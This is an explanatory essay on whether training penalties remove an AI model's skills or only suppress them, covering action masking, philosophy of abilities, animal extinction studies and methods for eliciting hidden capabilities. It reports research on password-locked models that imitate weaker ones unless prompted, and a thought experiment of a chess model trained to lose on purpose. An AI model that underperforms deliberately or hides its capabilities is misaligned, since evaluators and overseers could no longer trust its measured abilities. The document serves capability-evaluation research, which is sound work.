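# Whether penalties in training erase a model's skills or only suppress them

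## How restriction works on a fixed program and on a system that learns

A developer can train an AI model to stop producing an unwanted output by repeatedly scoring that output badly until it no longer appears. The skill behind the output may then be gone, damaged, or intact but unused. Anyone who relies on such training for safety needs to know which, because an unused skill might come back. The answer also matters to anyone who worries that discouraging one habit will weaken or remove an ability they wanted to keep.

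Most of these systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using fixed arithmetic and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the network responds to any input. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes a feature of its input, such as whether a sentence is in French.

A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, gets its weights in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes longest: the model learns to predict text from a broad collection of writing, and acquires most of its skills on the way. Any shorter training after that, on the same weights, is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from examples of the wanted output, and nothing scores its own attempts. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, each output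 gets a score, and the score makes similar outputs more or less likely. A penalty is a training signal that makes a particular output less likely. (Psychologists use "negative reinforcement" for something else, the strengthening of a behaviour by taking away something unpleasant.)

### One chess move, filtered and penalised

Castling is the chess move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook moves to the king's other side, usually to get the king to safety. In a conventional chess program, people wrote the instructions. One routine lists the legal moves, another scores the positions they lead to, and the program plays the move with the best score. If someone adds a filter that removes castling from the list, the program stops castling. If they later delete the filter, it castles exactly as well as it did before, because the other routines haven't changed. Comparing the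 code with and without the filter is enough to establish this, so nobody needs to play a test game.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself. Its network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end, and a search procedure then refines both. Whatever the network has learned about castling is stored in the same weights as the rest of its chess, so there is no separate castling routine that someone could switch off. Players usually castle before they attack, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, so knowing when to castle also involves knowing how exposed the king is and how soon the fighting will start.

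*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) includes a small calculation that shows how a filter and a penalty differ during training. The version here replaces the paper's abstract actions with chess moves. There are four candidate moves, the third of them castling, and each has a logit of 1.0. (A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to an option before it turns the scores into probabilities.) Equal logits give each move a 25% chance. The filter, called a mask, replaces castling's logit with a huge negative number just before the conversion, which leaves about 33% for each of the other three moves and practically nothing for castling. If training then rewards the first move, the updates to the four logits are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Castling's underlying logit is still 1.0, so the move becomes available again when the mask is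 removed.

If the mask is removed and the network chooses castling and receives a score of −1, the same formula gives +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 and +0.25. Adding these values to the logits in one step lowers the probability of castling from 25% to about 11%, and the change remains after the penalties end. Restoring the old probability requires retraining the network or loading a saved copy of the earlier weights. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a permitted action that turns out badly is therefore punished more than a forbidden one, because the mask blocks any update for the forbidden action.

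In this toy case, only the logits can be adjusted. In a real network, the logits are computed from layers of weights shared by every move and position, so lowering castling's score means changing weights that other moves also depend on. For the same reason, if training continues with a mask in place, rewards for other moves can shift the weights that determine castling's score. A filter added after training has finished avoids this.

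Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out how far a penalty can travel through shared weights. Their illustration is an agent in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so reinforcement learning pushes its probability down there. The staircase looks enough like the corridor, in the network's internal features, that the probability falls at the staircase too, before the agent has ever reached it. If the agent starts with *n* equally likely actions, its chance of descending at the staircase is at most

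e<sup>−K</sup> / n,

where *K* is the running total of the pushes that carry over. The proof assumes that logits are a linear function of the shared features and that those features overlap between the two places. In the deep networks that Zabounidis and colleagues measured, the correlation between features of visited and unvisited places ran from 0.4 to 0.8. Masking blocks this route. But the theorem starts from an untrained agent, so it concerns a skill that never gets established, and a skill that a model already has might hold up better.

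Huang and Ontañón's experiments also started with untrained agents, which had to gather resources in a small strategy game on maps of four sizes. With a mask, agents scored 40 on every map. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid command, agents on the three smaller maps ended up issuing no invalid commands but gathered almost nothing. A penalty of 0.01 worked on the smallest map and failed on the others. Removing the mask after training lowered the masked agents' scores to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, and they wasted many commands on units that did not exist or were not theirs. They had never had any reason to learn what to avoid. A filter therefore leaves a finished program unchanged, but it affects what a system learns if it is in place during training.

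### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction can sit outside the model, in its weights, or in what nobody ever taught it.

A current, full-scale example of the first case is a language model that the AI developer Anthropic released under two names in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users in fields such as biology and computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". They differ in the safeguards around them. For computer security, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes whatever looks related to hacking to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

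Anthropic reports that the classifiers fire consistently across its hacking evaluations, and infers that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. With safeguards off, the same weights produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built around flaws in the Firefox browser. A tester with access only to Fable 5.1 could easily mistake the product's mediocre performance for a limit of the weights. Anthropic had used this arrangement before. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement of the June versions, describes "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas for one group of users.

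The same release also has a restriction in its weights. After pretraining, Anthropic fine-tuned the model to behave as an assistant in line with the company's stated values, and both configurations include this fine-tuning. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. Relaxing the classifiers does not change this, because the refusals come from the model itself. The classifiers cannot have removed any of the model's skills, since both configurations have the same weights. The fine-tuning did change the weights, and the refusals do not show whether it removed any skill, so that has to be investigated.

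AlphaZero again supplies a case for the third place. Tomašev and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained a fresh network from scratch for each of nine altered versions of chess. In one version nobody may castle at any point. The network for that version has no castling skill to suppress, since the move never occurred in any game it learned from. In a second version the ban covers only the first ten moves. There the network had every reason to learn castling, and in a sample game Black castles on move eleven, at the first opportunity, and White does so straight after. For ten moves the two networks behave alike as far as castling goes, and only one of them can do it. (Developers of language models can similarly leave material out of training so that a model learns less of a skill.)

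### Turing on punishment

The contrast between a machine that follows its instructions and one that training alters goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He defined punishment as a signal that makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He added that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings. Penalties in modern training closely fit his definition of punishment.

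Turing distinguished two kinds of rule in a learning machine. The rules that govern learning stay fixed, and learning changes a second set that is only temporarily valid. He used this distinction to explain how a machine's rules can change even though they should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In a present-day network, the fixed part would be the arithmetic and the training procedure, and the weights would be the part that changes. A conventional chess program's ability to castle is in the fixed part, so penalties can't change it.

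Turing also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, even while able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He considered punishments and rewards a poor channel, because if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of signals given. A penalty for castling marks the move as unwelcome without indicating whether the network should lose its knowledge of castling or merely stop acting on it. Either change would satisfy the teacher. Turing did think that machines could unlearn what they had learned, but defining punishment by its effect on later behaviour leaves open what knowledge remains in the machine.

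### The argument for loss and the rival claim

Neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on 17 problems involving two. After a single round on the twos, with no penalty for answering the ones, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. This sharp fall in performance on old tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual explanation is again that the sums shared weights, so fitting the second set changed the weights that encoded the first. A lookup table, which stores each sum in its own slot, would not have this problem, but it also could not answer a sum it had not stored.

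That background gives the case for loss much of its force. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A penalty changes the learner itself. A filter stands between a program and its output, whereas a penalty alters the weights that produce the output.
2. The change reaches the machinery of the skill, and not only the choice to use it. In the chess network, that would mean damage to whatever recognises when castling is possible and worthwhile, on top of a lower probability for the move.
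3. Machinery that no longer earns reward decays. Once the network has stopped castling, nothing in training maintains the skill, and training on other things gradually overwrites it.

So the competence is lost.

Unlike an unused muscle, a network's weights do not weaken with time. A network that nobody trains any further will be the same in ten years. An unused skill decays only if continued training moves the weights it relies on, and how much they move may depend on what the training contains and how long it lasts.

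The rival claim is that the skill stays and the penalty only constrains its use. Its defenders can accept the undisputed first premise, that the weights change, but they deny that the change has to extend far into the network. The chess network might still detect the exposed king and represent castling as the natural remedy, while a modest adjustment near the output keeps it from playing the move. On this view, the penalty creates something like the conventional program's filter within the network's own weights.

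Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, state the general principle behind this view: a drop in a model's measured performance does not imply that its internal representations have lost the information supporting that performance. This applies even to the 1989 addition experiment, which tested the network's answers. A wrong answer to "one plus four" shows that the output has changed, but much of the old learning may survive underneath. However, Luo and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning on a narrower range of examples, with no explicit penalty on the patterns they had removed. Reinforcement learning with a penalty pushes directly against an output whenever the model produces it, and may not leave the same information intact.

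## What it means to have a capability that is never shown

The principle in Luo and colleagues' paper, that a drop in performance does not imply lost information, depends on distinguishing performance from capability. Performance is what a model does in a particular setting. A capability is what it can do under some suitable condition, whether or not it does so by default. The distinction is awkward to apply because most evidence for a capability is performance of some kind, and a successful penalty removes that evidence.

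### Why a yes-or-no definition fails

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can have some chance of producing the right output without being able to do the task. Their example is UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any text, including a flawless game of chess, so if that were enough for a capability, it could do practically everything.

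If having a skill meant succeeding in ordinary use, a model that declined a request would lack the skill, then gain it when a reworded request got it to comply. A better definition requires only reliable success under some condition, and Harding and Sharadin suspect that most machine learning researchers have this in mind. But this definition also counts successes that don't involve the skill. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding.

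*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning and reasoning, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a model has a capability with the model's probability of success on each task. Below a tiny threshold ε, the task counts as impossible for the model. Above a second threshold δ, the model can do it reliably, which excludes lucky guesses. The model is still learning the tasks in between. These thresholds deal with UNIFORM. However, the probabilities depend on the model's current weights, so if a penalty has pushed the probability of a correct answer below ε, the task is classed with those the model never learned.

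### A scale of recovery cost

Those two models differ in how much effort it would take to elicit the skill. That effort forms a scale with four regions.

| State | In normal use | Cost of getting the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | The skill shows | None |
| Suppressed | The skill no longer shows | Far below that of learning it anew |
| Degraded | The skill is weak or missing | Recovery is slow or incomplete, because part of the supporting machinery is gone |
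| Absent | The skill is missing | The same as for a comparable model that never had it |

The AlphaZero network that trained only on chess without castling belongs in the last row. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention, because no particular number marks where "far below" ends. The effort needed to bring a skill back also depends on the method. A reworded request or a few worked examples might be enough, or it might take a long run of training, so a failed attempt shows only that the method tried was not enough.

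Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer one exact currency for the cost, for supervised fine-tuning. They distinguish eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one, and point out that both can start from identical test scores. Their measure adds up the model's surprise at each training answer just before it learns from that answer, after subtracting the average surprise that remains on new examples at the end:

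EDL = Σ (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − L<sub>final</sub>).

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the surprise at answer *i*, −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the model assigned to it, so the total is in bits.

In an invented example, two models each give the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise, and both finish training at 1 bit. One stays at 10 bits for five examples before it improves, so its total above the final level is 5 × 9 = 45 bits. The other stays there for 500 examples, and its total is 4,500. Testing their answers before training would not have distinguished them. Relearning savings, the share of training that a model saves compared with one that never had the skill, is a similar but rougher measure. A low total is informative only if the training worked, since random labels also give a total near zero, as Donoway and colleagues show. Some of the early bits may also come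 from learning the format of the answers. Their paper consists of proofs and toy models, so it defines the measure but does not establish the total for any penalised model.

### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have explained unused abilities with the conditional analysis, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this view, a person can do something if she would succeed by trying. A swimmer on dry land can swim, because she would swim if she got into the water and tried.

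Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and any filters around the model.

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean that an output is directed at X, without claiming that a model has a will or an intention. Under their behavioural test, a model that is adding 23 + 34 should change its answer when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model ordered to answer 57 fails because it also gives 57 for 24 + 34. An evaluator then discards every output that was not an attempt and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a penalised model refuses 960 of 1,000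 chess puzzles and solves 36 of the 40 it attempts, it scores 3.6% on all the puzzles and 90% on its attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution where a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks, and the 40 puzzles in this example might have been the easy ones.

They apply the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and their preferences become the score. Their view is that this training mostly leaves the conditional intact and changes how often the model tries. They give several reasons:

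- it involves few updates relative to earlier training;
- the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs;
- a little further fine-tuning easily undoes it;
- suitable prompts get around it.

The first two reasons depend on how a developer runs the training, and a long run with a loose limit on departures would weaken both. The last two are better evidence, but only about skills that someone has recovered. If nobody has managed to bring back a harmful skill, we can't tell from this argument whether it is well hidden or gone.

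### Packed glass, live wires and red candy

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a kind of property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces through phrases such as "disposed to break when struck". The foam masks the disposition without removing it. Harding and Sharadin treat an output filter the same way, holding that the model keeps the ability even though the system of model and filter lacks it. The classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 fit this description. Because Harding and Sharadin's definition requires the ability to appear only under some set of background conditions, an evaluator can test the model without the filter.

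A penalty is harder to classify because it changes the weights. Tempering also changes the glass itself, by heating it, and nobody thinks tempered glass remains as breakable as it was before. The dispute between the argument for loss and its rival is over whether a penalty is more like tempering or more like foam packing, which protects a glass but leaves it fragile. The conditional analysis cannot settle this without evidence about the particular model.

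The conditional analysis can also attribute a disposition to something that lacks it. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, philosophers widely hold that counterexamples by C. B. Martin (1994), Alexander Bird (1998) and others refuted the simplest version of the analysis. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the untouched wire is not live. Fine-tuning a model to find out whether it has a skill risks the same mistake, because enough fine-tuning will teach the skill to a model that lacked it. The scale above therefore compares how much fine-tuning the model needs with how much a model that never had the skill needs.

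In 1968 Keith Lehrer raised a problem that bears directly on penalties. A woman has such a phobia of red candies that she cannot bring herself to reach for one. She would succeed if she tried, since her arm works and the bowl is in front of her, yet she can't take one. Roderick Chisholm had made a similar objection four years earlier. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, share some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

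Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose training worked so well that it never attempts to produce hate speech under any prompt, however hostile. They think most people would say that the training had removed the ability, while the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They add that the notion of trying here is so thin that they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value. If the model never makes an attempt, their evaluator has no outputs left to assess after discarding the non-attempts.

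*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) offers one reply. On its amended analysis, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her that would bring it about if she tried it. No such action is available to the woman with the phobia, so she counts as unable, which matches most people's intuition. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the strings that would carry out the action. A perfect penalty would bring this probability close to zero, so the model would count as unable.

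That gives the intuitive verdict, but it makes availability depend on what the model is likely to do, so a model with an intact but unreachable skill is judged the same as one that never learned it. This may be acceptable to someone deciding whether today's product is safe to use, but much less so to someone who expects others to fine-tune the weights.

Another reply is to compare the penalised model with the model it becomes after fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count a model before and after fine-tuning as two different models, and suggest that if very little fine-tuning is enough to produce a skill, this is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had it. In the candy case, a course of therapy might be enough for the woman with the phobia, whereas someone with a paralysed arm would need something else. Neither can take the candy today, but the woman with the phobia is much closer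 to being able to. The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a skill measures the same difference in models, even if "trying" has no clear meaning for a model that never tries.

Harding and Sharadin also allow a test of success to apply to a model's internal states. For example, an evaluator could check whether the model still represents the input features that the task depends on. The model would not have to attempt the task, but it could represent those features and still lack the rest of the skill.

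### Rats that knew the maze

Psychologists met the same problem with animals. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, and their errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and kept making many errors. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and within a day or so their errors dropped to about the level of the first group's. They had evidently been learning the layout all along without showing it. Tolman called this latent learning, a term Hugh Blodgett had introduced the year before.

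The knowledge in that experiment had never shown before the food arrived. A skill that shows and then disappears is closer to extinction, the decline of a learned response when reward stops. In *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, the psychologist Mark Bouton reviewed the evidence and concluded that extinction does not destroy the original learning. The animal learns something new, and this new learning depends heavily on the context where it happened. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues report in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* that an extinguished response can return in a different place (renewal), after a reminder of the original outcome (reinstatement), or after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), and that retraining can restore it quickly.

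Suppressed behavior can return in considerable detail. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats were rewarded for pressing only the middle lever in a row, and their presses clustered around it. When the reward stopped, the presses scattered. When the rats were put back in the original surroundings, they briefly pressed in the old pattern again. In a second experiment, in which any lever could produce a reward, the match with each rat's earlier pattern was moderate at best.

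Extinction only withholds a reward, so punishment is a better match for a penalty. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in one setting. In a second setting the lever still delivers the drug but sometimes also gives a shock, and the rats press much less. Back in the first setting they press more again, even though the lever no longer delivers anything. Shocks given at the same times, but unconnected with the animal's own presses, did not affect its pressing for food or cocaine, so fear of the second setting does not explain the suppression. The rats had learned that pressing could bring a shock in that setting, but they still knew how to press and that pressing used to deliver the drug.

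Replacing one response with another doesn't remove the old one either. In resurgence, an extinguished response comes back when a newer alternative is no longer rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) studied this effect in people in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*. A model rewarded for refusing instead of complying has a similar history, though this alone does not show that it would relapse similarly.

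### Where the comparison with networks stops

One clear difference is that extinguished fear in rats can return with time, while a network that nobody is training shows no such recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Gregory Quirk in which rats spent between 0 and 14 days in their home cages after extinction and showed more fear the longer they had waited.

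A second difference is the learning rule. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning, gives each association a single strength and corrects it by a fraction of the error on each trial. If the fraction is one fifth and the reward stops, a strength of 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and is about 0.01 after twenty trials. Relearning then takes nearly as long as the original learning, so by that measure the association is almost absent. The model therefore predicts that extinction is unlearning, and *The computational nature of memory modification* reports that this prediction is widely accepted to be wrong for animals.

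Networks also learn by correcting errors, and a network with one adjustable weight for each association would behave much as the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts. But large networks have many layers and can store an old association alongside a new one that overrides it. The animal results show that a learning system can work this way, but not that any particular network does.

Brains have regions with distinct roles in holding back an old response. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* (Plas, Tuna and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Designers don't give a language model a part for this job, although training might produce one. The comparison with maze learning may also be imperfect. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, supports at least some latent learning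 in animals, and that learning stored without it may be tied more closely to the format of the original experience. If so, a network could hold information in its weights but fail to use it for a new purpose, even without a penalty. However, *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims the first explicit evidence that language models, like animals, benefit from exploring without reward.

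Even in rats, the original learning does not always survive. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, Myers, Ressler and Davis taught rats to fear a signal, then began extinction training after different delays. When the training began 72 hours later, the fear readily returned afterward. When it began ten minutes later, the fear returned little or not at all, as though the extinction training had erased it.

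### A chess player trained to lose

In a thought experiment from an online discussion of how to test models for dangerous skills, trainers fine-tune a chess-playing model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They reward it for making them work hard for their wins and punish it whenever it beats them. Before long the model never wins. Someone who looked only at its results would conclude that it plays worse than its trainers.

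Losing a chess game narrowly takes skill. The model has to recognise winning moves to avoid them, and otherwise reply well to its opponent to keep the game close. Training that penalises winning therefore also rewards much of the knowledge needed to win, and might even improve it. If a model were penalised for playing chess at all, nothing in its training would keep the skill in use.

The example has limits, because a model that plays stubbornly but slightly worse than its trainers would satisfy them just as well. How much skill the reward maintains therefore depends on how strong the trainers are, since putting up a good fight takes far more skill against a grandmaster than against a beginner. If the model started out far stronger than its trainers, its extra skill could fade without affecting its score.

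Harding and Sharadin's test for trying helps tell the two possibilities apart. Suppose the trainer leaves a queen undefended. If the model takes undefended queens in level positions and passes them up only when taking one would win the game, the better explanation is that it is playing for a close loss. If it misses them regardless of the score, it may just be weak. The model might never try to win during games, so an evaluator could also show it a position and ask which side has the better move.

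Others in the discussion objected that developers usually want the skills they test for, such as programming, and so reward their use. They thought the chess case resembled only a minority of skills, such as those for building weapons, and that a little fine-tuning would probably stop a model from underperforming on those. They preferred to test a version trained to be as helpful as possible, with no safety restrictions. They considered the model before any fine-tuning a poor substitute, because such models do badly on long, open-ended tasks. This is a reasonable practical answer, but it assumes that the penalised skill is suppressed and easy to recover.

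### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

A public dispute in July 2023 involved the same distinction between lacking a capability and not showing it. A paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The March version correctly answered whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version did so 2.4% of the time. The share of programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had already complained that the model was getting worse, and news reports presented the paper as confirmation.

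Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test counted such code as a failure without checking whether the program was correct. Harding and Sharadin cite this result as a case where a superficial change in format looked like decline. The arithmetic test had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". By Harding and Sharadin's standard, neither version was testing for primes, because its answer did not depend on whether the number was prime. The March version's near-perfect score was a coincidence, as with the model that answers 57, because every number in the original test happened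 to be prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a general reason to expect stable capabilities. Most skills come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for each update, whereas fine-tuning is cheap and mainly affects behaviour. This was plausible for GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed what it did between the two versions, so nobody outside the company could check whether fine-tuning had damaged any capabilities.

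Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the arithmetic test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and reported that accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on that set, so this time the March version seems to have been doing more than guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That part, at least, could be because the model attempted the calculation less often, even if it could still do it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that for people whose prompts had stopped working, the practical effect could be much the same as if the model had lost the skill.

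## How to test whether a capability is suppressed or absent

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could examine only GPT-4's answers, and answers to one set of questions rarely show whether a skill is lost or just unused. An evaluator can also reword the task, sample many answers, retrain the model briefly, read its representations, or intervene on its internal activity. Each of these tests can miss a skill the model has or falsely indicate one it lacks, so it helps to try them on models whose hidden skills are already known.

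### Models with a known hidden skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues took a language model that was good at a task, such as writing code, and fine-tuned it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the skill is there and measure how good it is, then check whether a test run without the password detects the skill.

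Supervised fine-tuning on poor answers, not a penalty, hid the skill in these models, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about penalised models. The fine-tuning data also included good answers alongside the password, which kept the skill in practice, and a penalised model may get no such practice. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the related concern that hidden skills in realistic models may be less prominent and so harder to bring out.

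### Rewording the task

The easiest test is to prompt the model again with different instructions, another format or a few worked examples. If the success rate rises, the model had the skill, provided that the prompt did not supply it. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is a fair prompt, but including a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could look up the answers. Worked examples fall somewhere in between. Giving the same examples to a model that never had the skill would show how much they contribute.

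If prompting fails to bring out a skill, that is only weak evidence that the skill is absent, since nobody can try every prompt. Worked examples did not improve the password-locked models' scores, and guesses at the password helped only if they were very close to it. An evaluator who relied on those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the skill was missing. But Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to block more thorough prompting, so a better prompt might have worked.

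### Sampling many answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A skill that appears once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. In the other 37% of cases, the evaluator sees only failures. Raising the chance of at least one success to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

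The same arithmetic limits what a negative result can show. After 1,000 failures and no success, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. If a penalty has pushed the rate down to one in a million, a test of 1,000 samples has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the skill. Repeated sampling also needs some randomness, because a model set to always output the most likely token, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' scoring, gives essentially the same answer every time.

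A positive result can come from luck. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would have a pass@10, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples, of 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%. A long program that passes a thorough set of checks is much harder to produce by accident, so even one success is good evidence that the model has some of the skill, though it does not show that the model could succeed reliably.

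Reinforcement learning can recover a suppressed skill only if the model sometimes produces correct answers for it to strengthen. Greenblatt and colleagues studied models that hid a skill unless given a password. When the locked model imitated a weaker model that was sometimes right, repeatedly sampling answers and training on the best ones recovered most of the hidden coding performance. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model had instead learned to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, even though a full run sampled about 32,000 answers and the password still brought out the skill.

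### Brief retraining against a never-trained control

An evaluator can also fine-tune the model on the missing skill and count the steps it needs. Since fine-tuning can also teach a skill from scratch, a comparable model that never had it, the never-trained control, gets the same fine-tuning. Relearning savings are then

1 − (steps to relearn / steps for the control).

Suppose the control needs 1,000 steps to learn the skill. A penalised model that needs 50 has savings of 95%, which points to suppression. One that also needs 1,000 has savings of zero, as if it had never had the skill. One that needs 1,400 has savings of −40%, because relearning was slower than first learning.

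The measure goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885). He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then timed himself relearning them after delays of between about 20 minutes and 31 days. He expressed the time saved as a percentage of the original learning time, excluding the time taken by the recitations. He saved an average of 33.7% after one day and still saved about a fifth after a month, so even lists he could no longer recite had left a measurable trace.

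Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, proved that Ebbinghaus' savings do not depend on how strongly he first encoded a list or how long he took to learn it. He could use his own first attempt as the baseline. This is rarely possible for a language model, because it learns many skills at once during pretraining and nobody can say how many steps went into any one of them. Testing a model therefore requires a separate control, which introduces differences that Ebbinghaus did not face.

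Retraining on part of the old material gives another kind of evidence. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, and then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the original pairs, the other 90 improved almost as much early in retraining. Because the pairs were random, practising ten of them could not have taught the network the rest. Hinton and Plaut attributed the improvement to each pair being spread over many weights, so that retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. Each connection in their network had two weights, one that changed slowly and one that changed quickly and faded, so that the recovery could be temporary. They did not use Ebbinghaus's measure, which compares the steps needed to relearn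 material with the steps first needed to learn it. Hetherington and Seidenberg first applied that measure to neural networks in 1989.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar test on a language model after unlearning, which is training intended to remove specified knowledge. Retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items restored much of the model's accuracy on the remaining items, so it had not simply memorised the test answers. But real facts and tasks are less independent than random pairs, and practice on some sums can teach a model to add. A test that holds back some items therefore still needs a control.

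Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used a control model in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, one that had seen no stories with plot twists in pretraining. They fine-tuned other small story-writing models to stop including twists, then trained them to include twists again. At the start of this retraining, two of the fine-tuned models included twists as often as the control. The figures below give the share of the models' stories that contained a twist.

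| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model A | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model B | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-trained control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Model A reached 56% within 30 steps, and the control was still below that level after 300, so the savings exceed 90%. Both reached 75% between 300 and 3,000 steps, and the table doesn't show which was faster. Savings therefore depend on the target as well as the model. Almost all the percentages in the full table are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from about 16 stories. The early lead over the control is fairly large, but the difference between 75% and 81% could be a single story.

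In another experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that had learned to count several letters and fine-tuned them to count only one. Some relearned to count another letter in 100 to 1,000 steps, against about 4,500 for the control, a savings of roughly 78% to 98%. Others, which had rarely practised the fine-tuned letter during pretraining, took about 3,000 steps, a savings of about 33%. All this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on small models.

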